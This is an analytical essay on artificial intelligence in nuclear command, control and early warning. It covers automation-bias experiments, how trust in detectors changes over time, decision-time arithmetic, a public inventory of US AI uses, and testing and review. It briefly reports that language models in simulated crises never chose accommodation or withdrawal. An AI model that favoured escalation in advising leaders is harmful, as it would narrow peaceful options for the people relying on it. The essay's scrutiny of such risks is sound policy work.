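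An estimate of "close to zero" is too confident for the nine nuclear states taken together, because the total chance depends mostly on the one or two states most tempted to automate launch. The chance may still be small. Writers who treat a machine's decision to launch as the central danger of military AI overstate that danger, at least for the Western nuclear powers. But this judgment doesn't apply to launches ordered by a human, such as a president who orders a strike because a computer has wrongly reported incoming missiles, or one who fires early for fear of losing his submarines.

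## What human control leaves open when machines supply the warning and the advice

A president who launched nuclear weapons because a computer wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have kept a promise to leave the launch decision to humans. The phrase "human in the loop" conflates three jobs that different people usually do. Some people interpret the warning by judging whether the signals on their screens come from an attack. Others frame the options by deciding which responses the leader sees and how the briefing describes them. One person then gives the order.

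The sceptics' argument about automated launch is about who gives the order. Their critics reply that a leader acts on the information he receives, so if software does more of the interpreting and framing, its errors will reach him even if he alone can order a launch. A pledge of human control leaves this gap even if, like the American one, it covers actions that inform the decision, because a person can take part in such an action without being able to tell a true warning from a false one.

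As logic, the critics' reply is sound. It establishes that errors can get past human control, though not how many will.

People who work on nuclear weapons share the worry. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The study grew out of concern among NTI's scientific advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other new technologies can corrupt the information that human relies on. Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy could feed a president false signs of an attack or make him doubt a real one. The study presents a range of opinions and claims no consensus, so it is evidence that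 informed people take the problem seriously, but it does not measure how large the problem is.

### Two false alarms

Lin's argument that an AI would have mistaken the training tape of November 1979 for a real attack holds only if all the AI's data came from the tape. An AI connected directly to the radars and satellites would have found no sign of an attack there, and the mismatch would have been a strong reason for doubt. Engineers could also have the computer announce when a training tape is loaded, although that only guards against a mistake they already know about. Lin also wants people involved for the broader reason that they can sometimes guess at dangers nobody has foreseen, while AI depends entirely on its data. This contrast is weaker for a language model that can look up the day's exercise schedule, but somebody would first have to think of connecting it to the schedule.

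Stanislav Petrov's job in 1983 was to report what the Soviet warning system showed, so a rule reserving the launch decision for Soviet leaders would not have affected his choice to call the alarm a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes two ways AI could prevent a future officer from making that kind of judgment. A government that trusts its detector completely might cut the number of watch officers or take them out of the process. Or it might keep a human in the loop who trusts the machine so much that he no longer thinks to question it.

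Neither incident shows how often such errors occur or how often people catch them. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on. People also overrule machines that are right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. And the 1979 alarm began because a person mistakenly loaded the tape.

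### Learning from attacks that never happened

A machine-learning detector needs examples of both attacks and harmless events. Sensors can supply the harmless ones, since states test missiles and launch satellites every year, but the attacks have to be simulated. Horowitz notes that this is true whether or not people label the examples.

Anyone simulating an attack has to decide how many missiles the enemy fires, from where, along what paths, and what each sensor would register. A detector trained on the simulation learns those assumptions. It may miss a real attack that looks different, or report an attack when something harmless resembles the simulation. Testing does not solve the problem, because the testers also lack real attacks, so a score of 99% on simulated attacks shows only how often the detector agrees with the simulation. An enemy who found out what pattern the detector looks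 for could also try to imitate or avoid it.

Lin's case is stronger than he makes it, because the 1979 tape was a simulated attack. A detector trained on simulated attacks would have learned to classify that sort of input as an attack.

One NTI interviewee wanted great care in developing and validating synthetic data for a task this important. Shaw and colleagues also suggest having several distinct models vote on each warning, so that one model's error would not be enough to raise an alert. How much voting helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. As an invented example, suppose each of three detectors raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and an alert needs two of them to agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false alert on any day is about 3 × 0.001², or roughly one in 900 years. If all three make identical errors, it is still one day in 1,000.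 The rate for detectors trained on the same simulated attacks would fall somewhere between the two, and the training tape would probably have triggered all three.

### What the experiments on automation bias measured

Psychological research can partly answer whether a watch officer would catch a detector's mistake. Most of this literature goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. The experiment had 80 student participants, half of them with the computer aid, which matches the account of the published study in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

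The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press the right button for each of 100 events. The aid announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map would not. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

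These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at between 81% and 82% when it was really 94%. So people can follow a machine too readily even while they underrate it, perhaps because checking takes effort and they have other things to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

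*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI advice in a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong. In most rounds, participants could then change their answer. After advice from an AI, the predicted chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the familiar pattern in which a little knowledge leads to overconfidence.

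Their figures include every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so they measure how readily people defer rather than how often deferring does harm. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

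| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

On both measures, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing" as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and think military training may be the reason, though they cannot prove it.

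I would put less weight on the last row.

The paper describes the rounds it analysed as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and it counts 516 of them for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, 44% of them with an AI adviser, which comes to about 519 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who first answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would appear in the table as having rejected correct advice.

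The comparison between the groups also has a weakness. With only two possible answers, a practice score of 52% is hardly better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets kept their advantage after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but they may also have tried harder. Still, the result is evidence against an assumption in the earlier study, in which Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who do such work.

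Nuclear warning crews differ from all of these participants in ways that suggest crews would do better than students. They are professionals who work in teams, follow procedures and know their equipment, and they have minutes to assess a warning, while the cadets had seconds. They also know how serious a mistake could be, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose.

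Real errors are rare, however, which could make automation bias more likely in a warning center than in the experiments. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. An officer might serve for years without seeing a warning system report a false attack. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The aircraft test also could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. The experiments give reason to expect some automation bias in a warning center, but they cannot show how often it would occur.

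### Three stages of trust

Horowitz uses these findings in a model of how trust in a technology changes over time. Each stage predicts a different kind of accident.

In the overconfidence stage, a military fields a detector too early, and its crews believe a false alarm or stop looking for attacks the detector has missed. Leaders may also overrate AI surveillance and therefore take chances in a crisis. Horowitz's military example is the Patriot air-defense system, which mistook friendly aircraft for threats in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths in those accidents, which they attribute to both machine error and a habit of deferring to the automated settings. Hype does little harm, however, if the military never fields the technology.

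A trust gap follows, in which the technology has improved but early failures have made people suspicious. Accidents then typically happen because people ignore a machine that is right. If an AI correctly identified an alarm as false, commanders might instead believe the older system that had raised it. Horowitz cites a survey in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to equally capable drones.

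In the final stage, calibration, people have learned from experience how well the system performs, so accidents of both kinds should be least common. Some would still happen, because even a crew that knows exactly how reliable its detector is can be unlucky.

Horowitz presents the model as notional. He notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment, and that an accident can set adoption back. He also thinks that trusting AI slightly too little could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

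It is harder to see how a warning crew would learn to match its trust in a detector to the detector's reliability. Crews can learn from experience how a detector handles missile tests and satellite launches, but not how it handles an attack. Skitka's results with students are also a problem for the model, because the students rated the aid below its true reliability and still deferred to it. Correcting what people believe about a machine may not be enough to change how they use it.

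### Why AI might still make warning safer

Sceptics reply that software might prevent some human errors. Horowitz observes that tired, angry and badly trained people make lethal mistakes. The NTI interviewees often expected AI to make warnings more reliable, because it could combine data from more sensors and notice anomalies that people overlook. Militaries also have good reason to train warning crews against automation bias.

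Skitka's experiment supports the sceptics more than its reputation suggests. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it. The NASA report shows that they did so on the events the aid failed to announce, but that over all 100 events the students with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid helped on ordinary events and hurt on the rare ones where it failed. That trade-off might be acceptable for an airline. In nuclear warning, a single rare failure could outweigh years of better routine performance, so the average is less informative.

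A simple product shows what the two sides would need to know. Let *f* be the number of false alarms a year that the machine raises, and *c* the chance that the crew believes one. Then

**false alarms believed per year = f × c**

Suppose an old system raises a false alarm once in ten years and the crew believes one in twenty. That gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 believed false alarms a year. An AI that raises a false alarm once in a century would produce more only if the crew believed over half of them, so the sceptics could be right even if crews trusted the AI considerably more. If crews followed false alarms as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, about 8% of the time, the figure would be 0.0008. If they obeyed as often as Skitka's students obeyed false instructions, about 65% of the time, it would be 0.0065, slightly higher than the old system's. The starting figures are invented, and neither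 experiment involved a warning crew. But the example shows that neither a better detector nor proof of automation bias settles whether AI raises the risk, which depends on both the false-alarm rate and how often crews believe the alarms. None of these studies measures both for the same warning system.

Training can lower *c*, within limits. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Those who had automation bias explained to them obeyed an average of 2.59 out of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on how many events they missed. An order to verify every instruction, a reminder on the screen and a second crew member made no significant difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* adds that simple practice does not cure complacency. The sceptics are right that crews can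 be trained, but these results give little reason to expect that an extra officer or a rule about double-checking would be enough.

### Who writes the list of options

Even when a warning is true, a president has to choose a response. One specialist interviewed by Shaw and colleagues pointed out that leaders would choose under extreme time pressure from options prepared in advance, and might not know how to adjust them. Another feared that language models would make this worse. A model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and a president who might never have rehearsed such a decision could take the polish as a sign that experienced subordinates had already thought the matter through.

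Human staff can also leave out an option or describe it unfairly. Shaw and colleagues suggest that AI could even widen the choice by exploring many diplomatic ways out of a conflict and finding some that would not occur to a person. That would depend heavily on the model. The language models in Payne's simulated crises never chose accommodation or withdrawal, and a staff that relied on such a model might give the president a list with no peaceful option.

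The experiments on automation bias are of little help in judging whether people would notice that a machine's list of options was incomplete. Participants who identified an aircraft could check the answer against its wings and tail, but a list of options comes with nothing to show that one is missing. The concern is plausible, but for now it rests on the judgment of a few interviewees.

### When AI gives leaders more time, and when it gives them less

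Horowitz sets out the sceptics' most attractive claim, that recognising a launch faster could give a leader more time to think. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slower deliberation, and suggests that extra minutes would allow more deliberation.

Let *W* be the time from launch to impact, *A* the time needed to detect and assess the launch, and *E* the time needed to carry out an order. A leader who wants to fire before the warheads land has

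**D = W − A − E**

in which to decide. With invented values of 25 minutes for *W*, 8 for *A* and 7 for *E*, he has 10 minutes. If AI cuts the assessment to 4 minutes, he has 14.

The leader gets those minutes only if several things go right. Officers must be able to check the AI's conclusion quickly, because resolving an unexplained conclusion that contradicts the older sensors could take more time than the AI saved. Lin stresses that people generally cannot follow how an advanced machine-learning system reaches its conclusions, which makes such a delay more likely. The officials between the sensors and the leader must not use up the extra time themselves. If the enemy's missiles get faster in the meantime, AI will only offset the time lost to their speed. The extra minutes are most valuable if new evidence can arrive during them, such as a radar reading that confirms or contradicts a satellite's.

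AI can also shorten the time for a decision by making a faster response possible. Suppose that missiles fired from a nearby submarine arrive in 12 minutes, with the other values unchanged. Then *D* is 12 − 8 − 7, or minus 3 minutes. The leader cannot fire before impact, so he has to decide afterwards, if he survives. If AI reduces the assessment to 3 minutes, *D* becomes 2 minutes. He can now fire before impact if he decides within those two minutes, though he is still free to wait. But if a government adopts launch on warning because the new system makes it feasible, the decision has to be made in two minutes based on a detector's warning, rather than after the attack, when the damage is no longer in doubt. Fast conventional fighting could push leaders the same way.

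Whether AI lengthens or shortens the time leaders take to decide depends largely on how their government plans to respond to a warning. A government confident that it could retaliate after an attack can use the minutes AI saves to check the warning, and can wait if the check is inconclusive. A government that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in a first strike has more reason to use a faster warning to fire sooner, and would have less chance to discover that the warning was false.

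## How far AI has entered nuclear command systems

A warning crew can't defer to a machine that nobody has installed. Sceptics use this point to argue that AI in nuclear command is a minor matter for now:

1. NC3 modernization mostly replaces old satellites, aircraft, radios and software with newer ones that do the same jobs.
2. AI enters in small steps, slowly, and only in supporting tasks such as maintenance and cybersecurity.
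3. AI in nuclear command therefore adds little to the risk of nuclear war.

Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who direct Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, find little evidence that the past decade's technology has significantly changed any nuclear state's strategy. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), they see "mostly a focus on newer versions of old military platforms" and attribute much of the talk of a revolution to boosterism and to corporate and military interests.

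People who call this process incremental may mean that each step is small, that the steps come slowly, or that together they have little effect. The sceptics' conclusion depends on the last claim, which does not follow from the other two. A filter that deletes radar tracks it classifies as false may be a tiny part of the network, but if it deletes a real missile's track, nobody further along will see that missile. Slow changes can also add up. To use invented numbers, if the military makes one upgrade a year and each has a 1% chance of introducing a hidden fault, the chance of at least one such fault in twenty years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An upgrade can also remove a fault, so the overall effect depends on what each change does.

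### What the United States is replacing

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a network of more than 250 components that the military built over decades in separate programs. Its equipment last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which is also the source for this table, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernizing the network will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

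| Job | Current equipment | Replacement | Request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches from space | SBIRS infrared satellites, deployed from 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR satellites, then many more in lower orbits | $3.5 billion, plus $9.4 billion assumed from a separate law |
| Hardened communications | AEHF satellites, first launched in 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM satellites | $1.3 billion |
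| Airborne command center for the president | E-4B, a Boeing 747 from the 1970s | E-4C | $1.8 billion |
| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B, a Boeing 707 that first entered service in 1989 | E-130J; the E-6B can fly until fiscal 2038 | $1.2 billion |
| Launching land-based missiles from the air | E-6B | Not yet chosen | – |
| Warning radars, and the system that combines radar and satellite data | Several radar types | Periodic upgrades | – |

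This largely supports the first premise, since each new item takes over the job of an older one. The Congressional Research Service mentions AI only in its passage on keeping a human in the loop, not in its descriptions of the equipment. But a short guide to multibillion-dollar satellites and aircraft would probably leave out most software. A $200 million software contract would be about 0.13% of the $154 billion.

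The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes a shift from analog equipment to digital replacements that promises more speed and resilience but brings "unprecedented vulnerabilities". Cortino and Murphy warn that the new communications rely on internet-like networks that the military may not have tested for every kind of wartime damage. Those weaknesses would exist without AI, so counting them as AI risk would overstate it. However, digital equipment makes it easier to add AI later.

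### Where officials name AI

Officials and journalists often blur the difference between AI systems in use and ones that somebody would like to have. In this section, a use is fielded if people rely on it in their work, tested if it is on trial, funded if someone is paying to develop it, and proposed if an official has only suggested or announced it.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear operations, testified to the Senate in 2025. The Carnegie Corporation cites his testimony as evidence that the United States is already integrating AI into its nuclear weapons systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) quotes what appears to be the same testimony, in which Cotton says that STRATCOM "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's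 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, nevertheless sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or formal decision procedures. Going by the quoted words, the Carnegie Corporation presents a plan as already under way, while Shanahan gives the plan too little weight.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in an interview published in June 2026 that his staff increasingly used AI to speed up planning for routing and asset management (DefenseScoop, *Combatant commands generating war plans faster and sooner with AI*). That sounds like logistics, and STRATCOM also supports other commands, so his statement does not show that AI is writing nuclear war plans.

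The clearest current example of AI inside NC3 is cybersecurity. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that work on this use was continuing. There is less evidence for maintenance, the other use that sceptics usually mention. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggests that AI could predict when systems need maintenance and help plan upgrades, but does not report that it is being used this way.

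Automation of missile warning is further along than the sceptics' description implies. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while people interpret the results. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

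Other AI systems are used alongside nuclear command but are not part of it. The best known is Maven, which analyzes intelligence and operational data. Defense One (2026) reports that it helped American forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the Air Force gave Rhombus a $200 million contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. The article infers from this and similar evidence that such AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal, but the contract shows only that the Air Force is paying for decision support. Rhombus's product reportedly got about 25,000 of its 32,000 predictions (78%) right in 2023, but this means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

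| Use of AI or automation | Part of NC3? | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of missiles | Yes | Fielded, though not necessarily with machine learning |
| Cybersecurity of NC3 | Yes | Under way, stage unclear |
| Removing false missile tracks | Missile warning | Under development in 2024, later status unclear |
| Combining data on missile threats | Possibly | Proposed, September 2026 |
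| Predicting maintenance, planning upgrades | Yes | Proposed |
| STRATCOM's routing and asset management | Adjacent | Fielded and growing |
| Rhombus's decision platform | Adjacent | Funded |
| Maven | Adjacent | Fielded |

No tests of these uses inside NC3 are publicly known. Software is normally tested before anyone relies on it, so the military may be testing these uses in secret.

The second premise therefore needs correcting. As far as the public can tell, AI has a small role in American nuclear command, but mostly because the more consequential projects, which go beyond maintenance and cybersecurity, are at an early stage.

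### Russia, China and Britain

The evidence for an incremental approach is almost entirely American. China and Britain have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Russia has made no equally clear commitment, though it says that human judgment plays a decisive role. None of these statements covers what software the country's warning crews use, and none of the three countries has a public inventory comparable to the American one. Perimeter shows that Moscow was willing to automate, but that system did not need AI.

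Shanahan writes that the line between nuclear and other military networks is even more blurred in some other nuclear states than in the United States. He doesn't name them, but if he is right, AI could more easily reach their nuclear decisions through conventional systems. The American inventory may not be typical, but the fact that Russia and China disclose less doesn't mean they are moving faster.

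### Is nuclear AI taking a back seat?

In their June interview, Scharre and Depp said that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. They thought the department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Three months later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that integration was already under way.

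These statements are compatible. Scharre and Depp were answering a question about priorities, and they said that a low-priority project can still make progress. Williams counts more activities as nuclear than they do, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise and the systems that support it. Scharre and Depp cite various uses of AI as evidence that the Pentagon is focused elsewhere, but Williams sees some of them as ways for AI to influence nuclear decisions. Both articles mention the war with Iran.

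Scharre and Depp's description of how much AI NC3 contains today fits the public evidence better than Williams's. Williams says that AI is already moving into applications across the nuclear enterprise, but her examples are conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and she writes of AI's "potential role" in nuclear operations. She doesn't identify a specific AI tool fielded in nuclear command in the article. ChinaTalk was similarly vague in introducing its interview with Vaddi and McGuire, saying that AI was "starting to creep into" command and early warning.

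The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI has to be inside NC3 to affect nuclear risk. Shanahan thinks it does not. He considers indirect integration through neighboring systems "all but certain", and fears that leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were told. This is a reasonable argument for looking for risk in those neighboring systems, but it doesn't show that the risk is already large.

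### How small changes could combine into an accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to worry about small changes in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow described a system as having interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators did not plan and can't easily see. It has tight coupling if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to interrupt the sequence. He argued that in a system with both properties, minor failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, even if the operators are competent. He called such accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they result from the structure of the system.

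His theory also explains how a safeguard can add danger. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied it to American nuclear weapons. One of his cases was a nuclear-armed B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The Air Force had sent it to watch over the warning radar there, to help tell a real attack from a broken communications link. If the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, American commanders would have lost contact with the station and detected a nuclear blast, as they would in a Soviet first strike.

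Shanahan's worry resembles Perrow's theory, though his article doesn't name it. An error in one AI model could pass to others and return amplified, while automation bias keeps people from stopping it. For example, an image-recognition model might mistake some trucks for missile launchers. A language model could then summarize the report without mentioning the uncertainty, leading a planning tool to recommend a higher alert. If the enemy noticed the alert and moved its real launchers, the image-recognition model would detect the movement, which would seem to confirm the original mistake. This could happen even if each tool was a small purchase that had passed its own tests.

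The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of components. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 250 components have 31,125. Adding ten AI tools increases the number of components by 4% and the number of possible pairs by about 8%, to 33,670. Most components never exchange data, so the number of pairs that actually interact is lower.

New software can also make a system simpler. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to Defense One. This leaves fewer connections that can fail, but users who once had independent tools now share one, so a single error can reach all of them.

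Normal accident theory has a serious weakness as evidence because it gives no accident rate, and a long period without an accident does not refute it. Its supporters can always say that the accident has yet to happen. Its critics point to organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run dangerous and complicated systems with few disasters. American nuclear command has had frightening false alarms, but none led to nuclear use. The theory also applies to any addition to NC3, whether or not it uses AI, though AI probably makes matters worse where people can't trace how it reached a conclusion. The theory shows that small steps need not have a small effect, but it does not show that the effect is large.

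### Secrecy and guidance that lags behind use

Another reply is that the public list leaves out the most important uses. James McKeon, who works on nuclear issues at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, says much of the information about these integrations "remains inaccessible". A government would have good reason to hide an AI tool that helps it recognize an attack or choose targets, since an enemy could try to deceive the tool, but less reason to hide maintenance software. The public record therefore probably makes AI's role look more harmless than it is.

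The public record may also exaggerate how much AI nuclear command systems contain, because companies advertise their products and commanders asking Congress for money want their systems to seem modern. An outsider can't tell whether this exaggeration outweighs what secrecy hides, so secrecy should lower sceptics' confidence without raising their critics'.

Another worry is that rules lag behind practice. In September 2026, Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains much of the service's equipment, adopted an AI plan whose first phase gives it about six months to catalog its data and AI uses. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* says the command must finish that inventory before it sets up a governance board. The plan isn't specific to nuclear weapons, and an inventory is a sensible first step. But the need for one suggests that parts of the military adopted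 AI before anyone had a full record of where they were using it.

Congress has also concentrated more on the launch decision than on the software that informs it. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 includes a statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. For fiscal 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists many nuclear provisions, including a permanent minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles, but none on AI in nuclear command. Among the act's general AI provisions, the Institute for Law & AI highlights a committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing models. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by banning the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch and requiring rules on testing and human oversight before the military fields AI in weapons. The bill might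 still not cover a routing tool or an intelligence summary, because neither is a weapon.

### What testing can and cannot certify

Sceptics have a good answer to some of these concerns in what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. American nuclear command must always be able to carry out a president's order, and must never allow a launch without one or by accident. Few organizations set a higher standard, and an unreliable program should fail to meet it.

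In a chapter of Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025), Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student at MIT, argues that good average performance isn't enough for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because decision-makers need to know how a system behaves at its worst, preferably with a proof. Researchers can now provide such proofs for some kinds of AI. Ordinary testing checks only the inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can, in principle, show that every input in a defined range produces an output with a required property.

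But someone first has to define the range and the property. An engineer could perhaps do this for a filter that must never delete an object above a certain speed and altitude. It is much harder to define mathematically what makes an intelligence summary fair, or what distinguishes an attack from a provocative missile test. Tom Weis and Alice Saltini, also interviewed by the Carnegie Corporation, warn that the newest reasoning models can fail outside the conditions they were trained on, and that methods for verifying them are still immature. Some integration of AI into the nuclear system still seems inevitable to Fishberg. The difficulty of testing is therefore a reason to expect selective adoption.

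As another protection, American officials look for evidence of a missile attack from two independent sources before telling the president. The sources work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so if an AI misread the infrared data, the radar could still reveal the error. This works well as long as no single program processes both. A tool that merges the two streams, as the Defense Innovation Unit's plan might if the military applied it to nuclear warning, could find real missiles sooner, but it could also introduce the same error into both checks. Keeping an older, separate assessment alongside it would preserve the protection.

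Certification also covers only the systems the military submits. Nobody would expect an asset-management program to meet the always/never requirement, even if its output later influenced a nuclear plan. Shanahan notes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so even if every part were certified, their interactions would remain partly untested.

Williams describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Congress ordered a U.S. review in the fiscal 2022 defense act, and the Biden administration endorsed it. Williams wants every nuclear state to conduct new reviews that account for AI, because reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or that testing is adequate.

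Such a review addresses indirect effects better than certifying each part does, provided that the reviewers may look at adjacent systems such as Maven. But it covers a system at one moment, and a commercial AI model may change several times before the next review. Foreign governments would also have to take the results largely on trust.

### How long present practice is a good guide

Even if AI has little effect on nuclear command today, that may soon change, though the slow pace of NC3 programs gives sceptics some support. The Pentagon awarded the contract for the E-4C in 2024, and the Navy is keeping the E-6B airworthy until 2038. Sentinel, the next land-based missile, was originally due to be operational in 2030. Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel* now puts its fielding in 2033 and says the Air Force might add a digital radio link for launch orders between 2031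 and 2033. Those dates are uncertain, since ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors still see significant cost, schedule and design problems.

AI has been improving much faster. METR, a research organization, estimates how long a software task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. The figure therefore grew more than 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. If the trend lasted two more years, it would reach around 670 hours, roughly four months of full-time work.

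METR's trend is more relevant to planning and analysis, where a person can check a draft and where a tool that was useless two years ago may now save a staff officer a day's work. It isn't a forecast for missile warning, because METR's tasks are mostly about software, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and succeeding only half the time would be disastrous in NC3. The temptation to use AI can therefore grow quickly even if its reliability in a nuclear crisis does not improve.

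Long lead times slow the spread of AI only where the software has to wait for new hardware, such as a satellite or aircraft. If engineers chose a model in 2026 for a system entering service in 2033 and did not update the model, crews would get a seven-year-old model that testers had had time to study. To keep the model current, the military would have to replace it repeatedly and certify each new version. A planning staff could avoid both problems by installing a new tool on existing computers.

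Lead times can also shrink when politicians want them to. The defense act for fiscal 2026 created a program to develop new or modified nuclear weapons in five years instead of the usual ten to fifteen. The program does not cover NC3, but STRATCOM is setting up an alliance with companies and universities to bring in outside technology faster, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

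The sceptics' argument rests on how little the military uses AI now. It could reasonably hold into the early 2030s for AI built into new satellites, aircraft and missile communications. It may hold for only a few years for warning software, because the military upgrades those systems periodically and a company was already working on a filter in 2024. For planning and intelligence, it could be out of date within a year. The clearest sign that the argument no longer held would be a decision to let one AI system combine the radar and satellite evidence without an independent check.

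## Do funding and advocacy favor alarming findings?

Much about AI in nuclear command is secret, so readers depend on the judgment of the people who study it. Some sceptics distrust that judgment because they suspect that foundations pay for warnings, newspapers print them and campaigners repeat them, while researchers who find little to worry about get neither funding nor press coverage. Lin's impression that most of the writing is negative is consistent with this suspicion, but equally consistent with the danger being real.

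The literature could tilt toward alarm in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| How the tilt would arise | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Funders choose the questions | Grant records in which proposals to study dangers succeed more often than equally good proposals to study benefits |
| Authors shade their conclusions | Drafts that became more alarming after a funder read them, or researchers who admit to shading |
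| Journals and the press select dramatic results | Calm results of equal quality that nobody publishes or reports, or figures that grow between the paper and the headline |
| Advocates repeat the worst case | Campaign material that cites the highest estimate and omits the lower ones |

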